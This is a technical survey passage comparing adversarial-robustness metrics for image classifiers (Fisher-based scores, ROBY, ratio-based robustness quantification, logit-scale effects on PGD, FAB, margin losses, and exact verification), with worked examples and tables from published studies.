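The two ways of averaging give conflicting results for ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. The average of $1/\lambda$ needs care because a few very confident predictions can dominate it. For VGG16 it is 97,685.6, while the reciprocal of the average $\lambda$ (0.09) is about 11. If one image in 500 has $\lambda = 10^{-8}$, that image alone adds 200,000 to the average of $1/\lambda$. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, VGG16 had the lowest average $1/\lambda$ of the four models, at 1.04.

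Other data sets gave mixed results. On the chest X-rays, ViT-B-16 had a lower average $\lambda$ than ResNet18, and both attacks succeeded less often against it. On CIFAR-100, ViT-B-16 again had the lower $\lambda$, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded slightly more often against it (65.2%) than against ResNet18 (62.1%).

Comparing across data sets works even less well. The average $\lambda$ of ResNet18 was eight times higher on X-rays than on CIFAR-100, yet Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 62% of the CIFAR-100 images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons reflect the data as well as the network. They recommend the score as a diagnostic alongside attacks. They haven't yet tried it on the leading networks in RobustBench.

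### How tightly each class's features cluster

A network's last layer usually makes a linear decision, and the earlier layers arrange the inputs so that this decision is possible. Researchers call the vector that reaches the last layer the features of the input. If the features of cats form a tight group far from those of trucks, it seems plausible that an attacker must change an image of a cat more to make the network classify it as a truck.

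Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, turned this idea into a score that needs no attacks and no gradients. Let $f(x)$ be the features of input $x$. For each class $k$, they compute the average feature vector $c_k$, the centre of the class, and then two statistics:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{x \in \text{class } k} \|f(x) - c_k\|, \qquad D_{ij} = \|c_i - c_j\|$$

$A_k$ is the average distance of a class's $n_k$ inputs from their centre, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two centres. The score for a pair of classes is

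$$\text{ROBY}_{ij} = A_i + A_j - D_{ij}$$

and the network's score is the average over all pairs, after a rescaling for which the paper gives no formula. Lower is better. (One equation in the paper subtracts the within-class distance from 1, which would reverse its effect on the score. The version here follows the paper's algorithm.)

One can picture each class as a ball whose radius is its average spread. If two classes have spreads of 2 and 3 and their centres are 9 apart, the score is −4 and there is a gap between the balls. If the centres are 4 apart, the score is +1 and the balls overlap.

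The main test used ten networks, from the small LeNet to ResNet101, on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. None of them had adversarial training. Chen and colleagues compared ROBY with the success rate of PGD in two norms, measuring feature distances in the same norm as the attack. The correlation was 0.89 to 0.97 for $L_\infty$ and 0.97 to 0.98 for $L_2$, depending on the data set. ROBY took about 0.2 seconds per network and the attack took 16 to 31 seconds, which is the basis for the claim that ROBY takes 1% of the time. This saving is easy to believe, since ROBY needs one forward pass per image, while the attack on MNIST needed 40 forward and 40 backward passes.

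The correlations are harder to trust. On all three data sets, ROBY ranks the ten networks in exactly the same order as the attack does, in both norms. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks had $L_\infty$ success rates of 54.97%, 55.04% and 55.08%. Those rates differ by at most about 11 images in 10,000, far less than the sampling error, so even a perfect measure could easily have ranked the three in a different order.

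Chen and colleagues also state only one attack budget for each data set. If it applied to both norms, $L_2$ attacks should succeed no more often than $L_\infty$ attacks, because every change that fits the $L_2$ budget also fits the $L_\infty$ budget. But $L_2$ attacks succeeded more often in 28 of the 30 cases. Either the $L_2$ budget was larger and Chen and colleagues did not report it, or the $L_\infty$ attack was weak. Both possibilities make the success rates a doubtful standard.

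Another experiment repeated the comparison on MNIST with fully connected networks of increasing size. As the number of neurons per layer rose from 100 to 4,000, PGD's success rate fell from 99.98% to 87.3% and ROBY fell from 0.550 to 0.472. Adding three more layers lowered them to 74.9% and 0.335.

Adversarial training is a more demanding test because it is meant to change robustness a lot. ROBY, computed with $L_2$ distances on the original images, improved for 29 of the 30 networks after adversarial training, but often only slightly, as with ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, where it went from 0.4138 to 0.4133. On MNIST, the ordinary MobileNetV2 had a ROBY score of 0.295, better than nine of the ten adversarially trained networks, although PGD fooled it on 66% of images. The paper doesn't report attack success rates for the adversarially trained networks, but unless the training failed on most of them,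 ROBY ranks a fragile network above several robust ones.

This could happen because ROBY measures distances between features, whereas an attacker changes the input. A gap of 4 between two classes offers a lot of protection if a small change to the image moves its features by 0.1, and none if it moves them by 10. The score includes the gap but not the slope, which is how far the features move for a given change in the input. Ordinary networks trained in the same way may have similar slopes, so the gap could be enough to rank them. Adversarial training changes the slope, so the omission should matter most for networks trained that way.

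### How far the learned probabilities can be wrong

Both measures so far concern small changes to the input, although ROBY indicates their effect only indirectly. Robustness quantification instead concerns a change to the model. It treats a classifier as an estimate of the true probabilities and determines how wrong this estimate could be before a different class became the most likely.

In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) contrast robustness quantification with the usual practice of estimating how uncertain a prediction is. Estimating uncertainty is hard when the training data is scarce or differs from the data the classifier will later receive, because nobody knows how large the difference is. Robustness quantification finds how large the difference could become without affecting the prediction, so it doesn't need to know the actual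 difference.

To measure the robustness of a prediction, one enlarges a neighbourhood of alternative distributions around the learned distribution $P$ until at least one of them predicts another class. The robustness is the size of the neighbourhood at that point. A classic neighbourhood of size $\epsilon$ contains the mixtures $(1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon Q$, where $Q$ is any distribution. The $Q$ that changes the prediction at the smallest $\epsilon$ puts all its probability on the input paired with the second most probable class. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the input with each of the two most probable classes, the classes tie when $(1-\epsilon)\Delta = \epsilon$, so the robustness is $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$.

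This "global" version is weak because the joint probability of any particular input is tiny when there are many features and zero when the features are continuous. It also requires a generative model, which learns how likely each input is, but most neural classifiers learn only the probability of each class given the input.

Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, remove both restrictions by choosing a different neighbourhood. They compare two distributions by how far the odds between any two events can differ. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities of the two leading classes given the input, the robustness of the prediction comes to

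$$r(x) = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1} = 1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

The proof is that an alternative distribution must change the odds between the top two classes by a factor of at least $p_1/p_2$ to make the runner-up win, and one can construct an alternative that does so with exactly this factor. For the logits (4, 2.5, 0), the probabilities 0.81 and 0.18 give odds of about 4.5 to 1, so the prediction does not change if the odds change by a smaller factor, and $r$ is 0.78.

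For a softmax network, $p_2/p_1 = e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two largest logits. The measure is therefore $1 - e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the logit margin of the predicted class. It ignores the gradient. Suppose two linear classifiers both have a margin of 1.5 at some input, but one has a gradient norm of 3 and the other of 300. Both score 0.78, but the input is 0.5 from the first classifier's boundary and 0.005 from the second's. A high value means that the predicted class would stay the same despite an error in the probabilities, but it gives no assurance that the class would stay the same if the image changed. Lassance and De Bock state that their notion differs from adversarial robustness. They also warn that the measure can favour overconfident predictions, and recommend calibrating the model first so that its probabilities match how often it is right.

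The ratio adds information to the usual confidence scores when there are many classes. A prediction with $p_1 = 0.3$ and $p_2 = 0.03$ has a robustness of 0.9, even though the network assigns a 70% probability to the other classes. With $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, the robustness is only 0.33. With two classes, however, $r$ depends only on the highest probability, $p_1$, and ranks predictions in the same order.

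The evidence comes from testing whether these scores identify wrong predictions. One sorts the predictions by a score, discards the least reliable first and tracks the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy rises quickly if the score is good, so the average accuracy over the whole process summarises the score's quality. Detavernier and De Bock ran this test on six uncertainty scores and two robustness scores, using 14 small data sets and two kinds of generative classifier. The "local" robustness score, which alters the parameters inside the classifier, did best on 6 data sets for naive Bayes and on 7 for generative forests, a relative of random forests. No uncertainty score did best on more than 3 for either classifier. The "global" robustness score, which alters the whole distribution, was not competitive.

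The local score's lead grew when conditions got worse. With only 50 training examples, and a fifth of their feature values replaced at random, it did best on 9 of the 14 data sets for naive Bayes. This fits the argument that robustness is most useful when uncertainty is hardest to estimate. The result doesn't validate the formula $1 - p_2/p_1$, though, because the local score is a different measure that needs a specific type of classifier.

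Lassance and De Bock tested that formula separately, on 15 tabular data sets with classifiers built from decision trees. On the two data sets where they show the comparison, it sorted the predictions of generative forests better than the local score did. They also used it to decide which of two classifiers to trust for each input. Their two versions of this rule beat the single best classifier on 10 and 11 of the 15 data sets, by less than half a percentage point each time. After they corrupted 5% of the training labels, the versions won on 9 and 12, while none of the four rival selection methods won on more than 7. Neither paper tests a neural network, although Detavernier and De Bock name image classification as a promising next step because image data so often differs from the training set.

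## Does the score change when no prediction changes?

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the network predicts the same class for every input, including every input an attacker could construct. Only its confidence changes. Anyone can do this to a trained network by multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by that number. If a robustness score changes as a result, it depends on something other than which inputs the network gets right.

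### One network at two scales

Suppose a linear network with two classes classifies an input correctly. The logit of the correct class is 2 higher than the other logit, and the gradient of this difference has a Euclidean norm of 2. Multiplying the logits by 5 raises both the difference and the norm to 10.

| Measure at this input | Original logits | Logits × 5 | The network seems |
|---|---|---|---|
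| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| Correct under every change up to 0.5 | yes | yes | unchanged |
| Correct under every change up to 1.5 | no | no | unchanged |
| Norm of the cross-entropy gradient | 0.238 | 0.00045 | more robust |
| Norm of the margin-loss gradient | 2 | 10 | less robust |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix | 0.420 | 0.0045 | more robust |
| Worst-case cross-entropy, budget 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.0067 | more robust |
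| Worst-case cross-entropy, budget 1.5 | 1.31 | 5.01 | less robust |

The distance is the margin divided by the norm of the margin's gradient, $\|w\|$. Both grow by a factor of 5, so the distance doesn't change. The norm of the cross-entropy gradient is $\|w\|$ times the probability of the wrong class. That probability falls from 0.119 to 0.000045, which far outweighs the fivefold rise in $\|w\|$. The Fisher value, $p(1-p)\|w\|^2$, falls for the same reason. The margin loss has no softmax, so its gradient grows by a factor of 5.

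Under worst-case cross-entropy, rescaling can seem to help or harm the network, depending on the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$. The attacker can lower the margin $m$ by $2\varepsilon$ at the original scale and by $10\varepsilon$ after the multiplication. A budget of 0.5 leaves margins of 1 and 5, so the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is lower after rescaling. A budget of 1.5 takes the input across the boundary, to margins of −1 and −5, and the loss is higher after rescaling because the network assigns the wrong class a higher probability.

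Some measures in each family fail this test. The loss gradients and the worst-case cross-entropy fail in the loss-dependent family. Among the model statistics, the Fisher value fails, as does the ratio measure of Lassance and De Bock, $1 - p_2/p_1$, which rises from 0.865 to 0.99995. The measures that pass also come from both families. Exact robust accuracy uses the 0–1 error, while distance to the boundary and the chance of keeping the prediction under noise use no loss. All three are defined only by the predicted class, not by the size of the scores.

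Averaging over a data set can reverse the result again. Suppose nine inputs are like the one in the table, and the network misclassifies a tenth by a margin of 2. The cross-entropy gradient at the tenth input rises from 1.76 to 10.0, which raises the average over all ten from 0.39 to 1.00, even though the gradient falls almost to zero at the other nine. A low average can also come from low confidence. Dividing the original logits by 10 lowers the gradient at the first input from 0.238 to 0.090, because a nearly flat softmax output barely responds to the input.

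Scaling is only the simplest change that preserves every prediction. One could also replace the logit difference $g$ with its cube, which has the same sign as $g$ everywhere and so leaves the boundary where it was. In the example, $g^3 = 8$ and the norm of its gradient is $3 \times 2^2 \times 2 = 24$. Dividing one by the other gives 1/3, although the distance is still 1. The linear formula for the distance therefore passes the scale test but not this one, and the same is true of CLEVER's ratio of margin to steepest slope. (The ratio would still be a valid lower bound if the estimate of the slope were right.)

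The spread of the features has a similar weakness. Multiplying the features by 5 and dividing the last layer's weights by 5 leaves even the probabilities unchanged but multiplies the unrescaled ROBY score by 5.

### When the attack's loss depends on the scale

Robust accuracy stays the same when no prediction changes only if researchers compute it exactly. In practice they estimate it with attacks, and the loss used in an attack can make the estimate depend on the scale of the classifier's outputs.

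Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published as a defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same 100-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy each time, using 1,000 test images and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. At the original scale, almost every gradient coordinate was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits restored the gradients, which was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

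Their results on the full test set, with the logits at their original scale, show how wrong the first estimate was:

| Method | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.30% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 78.94% |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 47.99% |
| PGD with an automatic step size, on the difference-of-logits-ratio loss | 44.50% |
| AutoAttack, the full ensemble | 40.22% |

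Someone relying on the cross-entropy attack would conclude that this network loses two points of accuracy under attack, but it loses at least 41. Croce and Hein tried the attack with three step sizes, with and without momentum, and with their own automatic method, and every version left accuracy at 78.94%.

The reason lies in the formula for the gradient:

$$\nabla_x \ell_{\text{CE}} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

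When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $1-p_y$ and every $p_i$ in the sum are close to zero. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so small values do no harm unless they round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the margin is above about 17, and the other classes' probabilities round to zero at margins of around 90 to 100. A gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so the attack has no direction to move in.

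The effect is even larger for a second network, a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 trained with a new loss and without adversarial examples. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked it with PGD on the cross-entropy at a budget of 8/255, which left 90.2% accuracy. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size.

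The logits were too large in both cases, but they can also be too small for the attack to work well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the logits by 10 instead. It compares GAIRAT, which gives more weight during training to images near the boundary, with two other kinds of adversarial training. The figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031.

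| Training method | Published result, original logits | Hitaj and colleagues, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT goes from first place to last. The attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, so the lower figure in each row is the better estimate, and by that standard GAIRAT's lead of seven points turns into a deficit of about three. (Hitaj and colleagues retrained the GAIRAT network themselves, but their own tests over a range of scales also put its lowest accuracy at a factor of 10, and the lowest accuracy of the other two at 1.)

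Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to larger logits restoring the gradients. That can't be the whole explanation if the gradients were merely small, since PGD doesn't use their size. Scaling also changes the gradient's direction when there are more than two classes, because the formula weights the rivals by their probabilities, and this probably contributes to the drop. At the logits (4, 2.5, 0) from the earlier example, the strongest rival gets 92% of the rivals' total weight. At a tenth of that scale it gets only 56%, and much of each step goes toward raising a class that is far from winning. At ten times the scale it gets practically all of the weight.

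Failures this large are not typical. Croce and Hein tested 43 networks trained for $L_\infty$ robustness, and average accuracy under their automatic version of PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. For networks trained for $L_2$ robustness, the choice of loss hardly mattered. But an average gap of about five points is larger than many of the improvements reported for new defences, and nobody can tell from a cross-entropy attack alone whether a particular network is one of the extreme cases.

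### Cancelling the scale

The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which Bai and colleagues used in their attacks, divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change this loss, because the constant cancels. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it either, because the differences between logits stay the same. For the logits (4, 2.5, 0) with class 1 correct, the loss is $-1.5/4 = -0.375$, and it is the same for (20, 12.5, 0) and (104, 102.5, 100). Adding a constant also leaves cross-entropy and the margin loss unchanged, but multiplying by one changes both.

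The loss lies between −1 and 0 on a correctly classified input, and it is positive only if the classifier predicts another class. The denominator also directs the search towards points where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them, because the decision is about to change there.

That design works well for an attack, but the loss value would make a poor robustness score. If the third logit in the example rises from 0 to 2.4, the loss falls from −0.375 to −0.94, which looks like an improvement. But the correct class still leads the runner-up by 1.5, and a third class is now almost as close.

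With two classes the formula doesn't work, because there is no third logit. Once we ignore the scale and any added constant, the only information left in two logits is which one is larger. A graded measure of robustness for two classes must therefore use something besides the logits at the input, such as their gradients or their values at other points.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) uses the gradients. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly uses the linear distance formula to find the nearest boundary and moves there, but it also pulls the search towards the original image. At each step, it projects both the current point and the original image onto the approximate boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. When it finds a misclassified image, it moves 10% of the way back to the original and keeps looking for a smaller change.

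Croce and Hein prove that the FAB attack returns exactly the same image when the logits are multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to them. On the 110-layer ResNet, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling the logits, whereas PGD on the cross-entropy had reduced it only to 90.2%.

But a scale-invariant attack can still fail for other reasons. One of the defences in Croce and Hein's larger evaluation makes the classifier discontinuous. FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. PGD on the scale-dependent cross-entropy reduced accuracy to about 40%, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. This is why AutoAttack combines several different attacks.

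### A correct answer with the higher loss

Careful numerical work could fix cross-entropy's problems with rounding and awkward scales. But even with perfect arithmetic and a perfect search, the point with the highest loss may be one the network classifies correctly.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives an example that first appeared in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), a paper by Robey, Latorre and colleagues. Suppose there are ten classes, class 1 is correct, and an attacker can reach two points within the budget:

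- At point A, the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.11, class 2 a probability of 0.09 and each of the other eight 0.10. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.11 = 2.21$.
- At point B, it gives class 1 a probability of 0.49 and class 2 a probability of 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only $-\log 0.49 = 0.71$.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects A because the loss is higher there than at B. The network classifies A correctly, so the attack is recorded as a failure, even though B is an adversarial example.

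With $K$ classes, a correct prediction gives the true class a probability above $1/K$, so its cross-entropy is below $\log K$. A wrong prediction gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. A loss between $\log 2$ and $\log K$ can therefore come from either a correct or a wrong prediction. With two classes this range is empty, so the loss determines whether the prediction is correct. With ten classes the range runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and with the thousand classes of ImageNet it extends to 6.91.

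A worst-case cross-entropy below 0.69 therefore guarantees that no adversarial example exists within the budget, as long as the maximum is exact and not just the highest value an attack found. A value of 2 does not determine whether one exists.

The margin loss puts the two points in the right order. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin loss is $\log(0.10/0.11) = -0.095$ at A and $\log(0.51/0.49) = 0.040$ at B. The worst-case margin loss is the largest value of $z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$ over all rivals $j$ and all changes $\delta$ within the budget. Robey proves that if it is positive, the change that achieves it produces an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. Rescaling the logits changes this value but not its sign.

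Robey's attack searches for the worst change separately for each rival class and keeps the best result. That takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, and many more on a data set like ImageNet. Robey reports that with 30 steps per search and no restarts, the attack matched AutoAttack on leading robust CIFAR-10 networks. But the theorem requires the true maximum, which a gradient search can miss under any loss.

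The misordering also depends on the scale of the logits. If we multiply them by 16, the cross-entropy becomes 1.02 at A and 1.06 at B, and the attack selects the correct point. With a factor of 100, it is 0.0006 at A and 4.02 at B. Larger logits make cross-entropy behave more like the margin loss, until they are so large that the gradients round to zero. An attacker using cross-entropy therefore has to find a good scale for each network, as Hitaj and colleagues did by searching over a range.

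### Drawing the boundary

Plots can show the gap between a network's loss and its decision. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) took an image $o$, chose two directions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the space of possible images, and plotted two surfaces over the points $o + i\alpha + j\beta$ for many values of $i$ and $j$. The height of the first surface is the cross-entropy, and the height of the second, which they call the decision surface, is the logit margin of the true class.

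The cross-entropy plots had two defects. Large areas were blank, because the loss is almost flat wherever the network is confident and right. The plots also had no line separating right answers from wrong ones. With ten classes, no single loss value can mark that line, because a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can come from either a right or a wrong answer. On the decision surface, the boundary is the contour at zero, and the areas that were blank in the cross-entropy plots show how the margin varies.

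The plots also show how random noise differs from an attack. The zero contour was far from the image along a random direction, but sometimes less than one pixel level away along directions taken from the gradients of three attack losses, including cross-entropy and the margin loss.

Multiplying the logits by 5 leaves the zero contour in place but makes every peak five times higher and every slope five times steeper. Yu and colleagues describe ordinary networks as having sharp peaks and adversarially trained ones as having wide, flat plateaus. The width of a plateau, measured out to the zero contour, is a sound basis for comparing networks, but its flatness depends on the scale of the logits.

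The same problem affects the robustness indicator that they derive from these surfaces. They approximate the change in the margin with the Jacobian $J$ and the matrix of second derivatives $H$, and require

$$\max_{\delta} \big|J\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta\big| < t$$

where $t$ is the margin at the input. Rescaling the logits multiplies both sides equally, so the condition passes the test. But the indicator itself is only the average size of the entries of $J$ and the eigenvalues of $H$. Without $t$ to divide by, it grows with the logits.

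### A normalised divergence

A later paper from the same group addresses the scale directly. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, measure how far the predicted probabilities $P$ can move within the budget:

$$\psi(x) = \frac{1}{\max_{\delta} \text{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(x+\delta)\big)}$$

A higher score means the output is more stable. The Fisher value describes the same divergence for very small changes, while $\psi$ uses gradient ascent to search the whole budget. $\psi$ doesn't use the true label, so it is a model-statistics measure, although estimating it takes a search much like an attack.

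With ordinary softmax probabilities, $\psi$ fails the scale test badly. Yu and colleagues therefore replace softmax with a normalisation of their own:

$$\tilde z_k = \frac{z_k}{\max_j |z_j|} + 1, \qquad P_k = \frac{\tilde z_k}{\sum_j \tilde z_j}$$

Dividing by the largest absolute logit removes the scale, adding 1 makes the values non-negative, and the last step makes them sum to 1. Both versions were tested on CIFAR-10 networks after the weights and biases of the last layer were either multiplied or divided by 100.

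| Network | Version of ψ | Original | × 100 | ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, ordinary training | softmax | 0.96 | 0.012 | 1,677.8 |
| ConvNet, ordinary training | normalised | 58.3 | 59.5 | 57.9 |
| ConvNet, adversarial training | softmax | 39.6 | 5.33 | 377,443.3 |
| ConvNet, adversarial training | normalised | 182.5 | 183.1 | 177.4 |
| ResNet18, ordinary training | softmax | 0.963 | 0.0097 | 3,178.8 |
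| ResNet18, ordinary training | normalised | 110.9 | 110.8 | 102.5 |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | softmax | 17.11 | 0.158 | 128,089 |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | normalised | 193.0 | 192.6 | 172.5 |

The softmax version gives the ordinary ConvNet a score of 1,678 when its logits are divided by 100, compared with 39.6 for the adversarially trained ConvNet at its original scale. Under attack, the first network gets every image wrong, while the second still gets about 39% right. Changing the scale can therefore make a network with no defence appear far more robust than one with a real defence.

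The normalised version scores both adversarially trained networks above both ordinary ones at every scale. Its formula implies that the score shouldn't change with scale, so the remaining differences, up to 11%, probably come from the search for the maximum. More worryingly, the paper elsewhere gives ResNet18 scores of 67.9 and 162.7 for what seem to be the same two networks, without explaining the discrepancy.

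Unlike PGD, the normalised score also correctly indicated that a CIFAR-10 network trained by defensive distillation was not robust. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened probabilities of another. The distilled network had 72.3% accuracy under PGD on the cross-entropy but 0.0% under an attack on the margin loss. Yu and colleagues attribute the first figure to vanishing gradients. Their score for this network was 60.5, close to the 58.3 of an undefended one and far below the 182.6 of an adversarially trained one.

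However, unlike softmax probabilities, the normalised ones change when a constant is added to every logit, even though the prediction stays the same. For example, the logits (4, 2.5, 0) give probabilities of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22, but adding 10 to each logit gives 0.36, 0.34 and 0.31. Adding a constant to all the biases can therefore make a network seem more stable. The formula also gives a class a probability of exactly zero if its logit is negative and has the largest absolute value. If that happens at $x+\delta$ but not at $x$, the KL divergence is infinite. Subtracting the average logit before dividing would fix the first problem but not the second.

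### When confidence should count

Supporters of loss-dependent measures can reasonably reply that the test counts only the predicted class as the prediction. Someone who uses the network's probabilities would say that multiplying the logits by 5 changes every prediction, so the score should change too.

Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a doctor whenever the network's top probability is below 0.9. In the two-class example, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 before the multiplication and 0.99995 after it, so a doctor would check only the first answer. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can make both networks wrong. The original network then gives the wrong class a probability of 0.73, so a doctor still sees the scan, but the rescaled network gives it 0.993, so the hospital accepts the wrong answer without a check. The second error is therefore worse for this hospital,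 and worst-case cross-entropy is correspondingly higher, at 5.01 compared with 1.31. Distance to the boundary doesn't reflect this difference, since it is 1 for both networks.

Confidence can also matter to the person running the attack. Croce and Hein point out that maximising cross-entropy lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, which helps against defences that add randomness. If the network's prediction varies between runs, an attack that barely crosses the boundary may succeed only half the time. In their tests of nine such defences, the attack using cross-entropy was always stronger than the one using the scale-invariant loss, by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

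The reply justifies using a loss as the quantity to measure when that loss describes harm to somebody, but not using cross-entropy as a stand-in for the 0–1 error, since robust accuracy is defined by the predicted classes. It also doesn't justify measuring robustness by the gradient at the original input. At a budget of 1.5, the rescaled network is the more dangerous one for the hospital, yet its cross-entropy gradient is about 500 times smaller.

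A sensible compromise is to calibrate the networks before comparing them, as Lassance and De Bock recommend for their own measure. For example, one can multiply each network's logits by the factor that minimises cross-entropy on held-out data. Two networks whose logits differ only in scale then have the same logits and get the same score, while the scores of other networks still reflect real differences in how their confidence responds to an attack. But a factor that suits clean images may leave a network badly overconfident on altered ones, so the score depends on which data are used for calibration.

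## Which measures rank networks correctly?

Calibration can put two networks on a common scale, but the score may still rank the less robust network first. Checking a ranking requires knowing the correct order, and sometimes no correct order exists.

### When there is a right order

Giraudon and colleagues state a minimal condition that any robustness score should meet. If two networks are equally accurate, and every correctly classified input lies further from the first network's decision boundary than from the second's, the first network must score at least as high as the second.

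Few people would object to this condition, but it doesn't settle most comparisons. Suppose networks A and B both classify every test image correctly. For A, half the images lie at distance 1 from the boundary and half at distance 10. For B, the same two halves lie at distances 3 and 6.

| Summary | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 5.5 | 4.5 | A |
| Smallest distance | 1 | 3 | B |
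| Robust accuracy at budget 2 | 50% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at budget 8 | 50% | 0% | A |

The rankings in all four rows are correct, because a ranking is correct only relative to a norm, a set of images and a way of summarising the distances. The usual reference is robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget, which gives a definite order if someone can measure it.

### Validating a measure against an attack

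Researchers usually check a new measure against the success rate of an attack, as they did for the Fisher score and ROBY. But that rate depends on the attack's loss and budget, and the attack may miss more adversarial examples on some networks than on others. If it does, the ranking used as the reference is wrong, and a measure with the same weakness as the attack will look more accurate than a better measure.

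*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained to lower its loss on the worst of many random perturbations. The network's accuracy was 33.45% under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under a 20-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. A measure that rated this network only as robust as an undefended one would fail validation against PGD but pass validation against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

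The evaluation is even more circular when researchers test a network with the same algorithm that generated its adversarial training examples. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* shows how this can go wrong in an experiment with LeNet, a small network for MNIST, and two tools that look for the nearest adversarial example within 20 of the 255 pixel levels.

The two tools were the loss-based search of Szegedy and colleagues and the paper's own method, which uses linear programming. A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off, so the paper's method searches only the region around the image where every unit stays in its current state. It finds the nearest point in that region at which the network predicts the runner-up class.

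The paper compares the original LeNet with two versions of it, each fine-tuned for two rounds on the examples from one tool. For each network, the table gives the share of test images for which each tool found an adversarial example.

| Network | Loss-based search | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on examples from the loss-based search | 0.99% | 6.97% |
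| Fine-tuned on examples from linear programming | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Each tool ranks the network trained on that tool's own examples as the most robust. The first fine-tuning removed a quarter of the adversarial examples as measured by the loss-based search, but less than 3% as measured by linear programming. The paper concludes that the network had overfitted to one tool's examples.

An attack that finds more adversarial examples gives a better estimate, which favours the ranking from linear programming. That ranking could still be wrong, because the linear programming search covers only one linear region and one rival class and may miss many adversarial examples. A third method, the fast gradient sign attack, found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images, while the other two found 132 and 715 for the same network and budget.

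The two fine-tunings differed in the required logit margin as well as the search. For the linear programming examples, another class's logit had to exceed the original class's by at least 3.0, but for the others the required margin was only 0.15. This may explain part of the difference between the resulting networks.

### What exact verification adds

Exact verification provides a reference that doesn't rely on an attack. The linear program fixes every ReLU unit in its current state, whereas an exact verifier covers every combination of on and off states that the budget allows. The branch-and-bound method splits the problem into cases, one unit at a time. It bounds the margin in each case and drops the cases in which no rival class can win. It either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists, so the answer doesn't depend on a loss or on informative gradients. But each extra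 unit can double the number of cases, which restricts the method to small networks.

*Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) used distances from such a verifier for three MNIST networks and up to 1,000 images per network. For each image, the verifier searched in steps of 0.002, about half a pixel level, for the largest $L_\infty$ budget at which the prediction holds.

They propose comparing networks by a low quantile of these distances, which they call the robustness margin. For a tolerated failure rate $\sigma$, it is the budget $\varepsilon_\sigma$ that satisfies

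$$P\big(\Delta(x) < \varepsilon_\sigma\big) = \sigma$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$, 95% of correctly classified images keep their class under every change smaller than $\varepsilon_\sigma$. The argument for this measure is that people who run safety-critical systems know what failure rate they can accept, but few could name a sensible limit on pixel changes.

The ranking of the three networks depends on how the distances are summarized, even though the distances are nearly exact. One network has the largest average distance, and another has the largest minimum. These two tie at the 5% quantile, and both rank above the third. We therefore can't choose between an average, a quantile and a minimum by measuring the distances more accurately.

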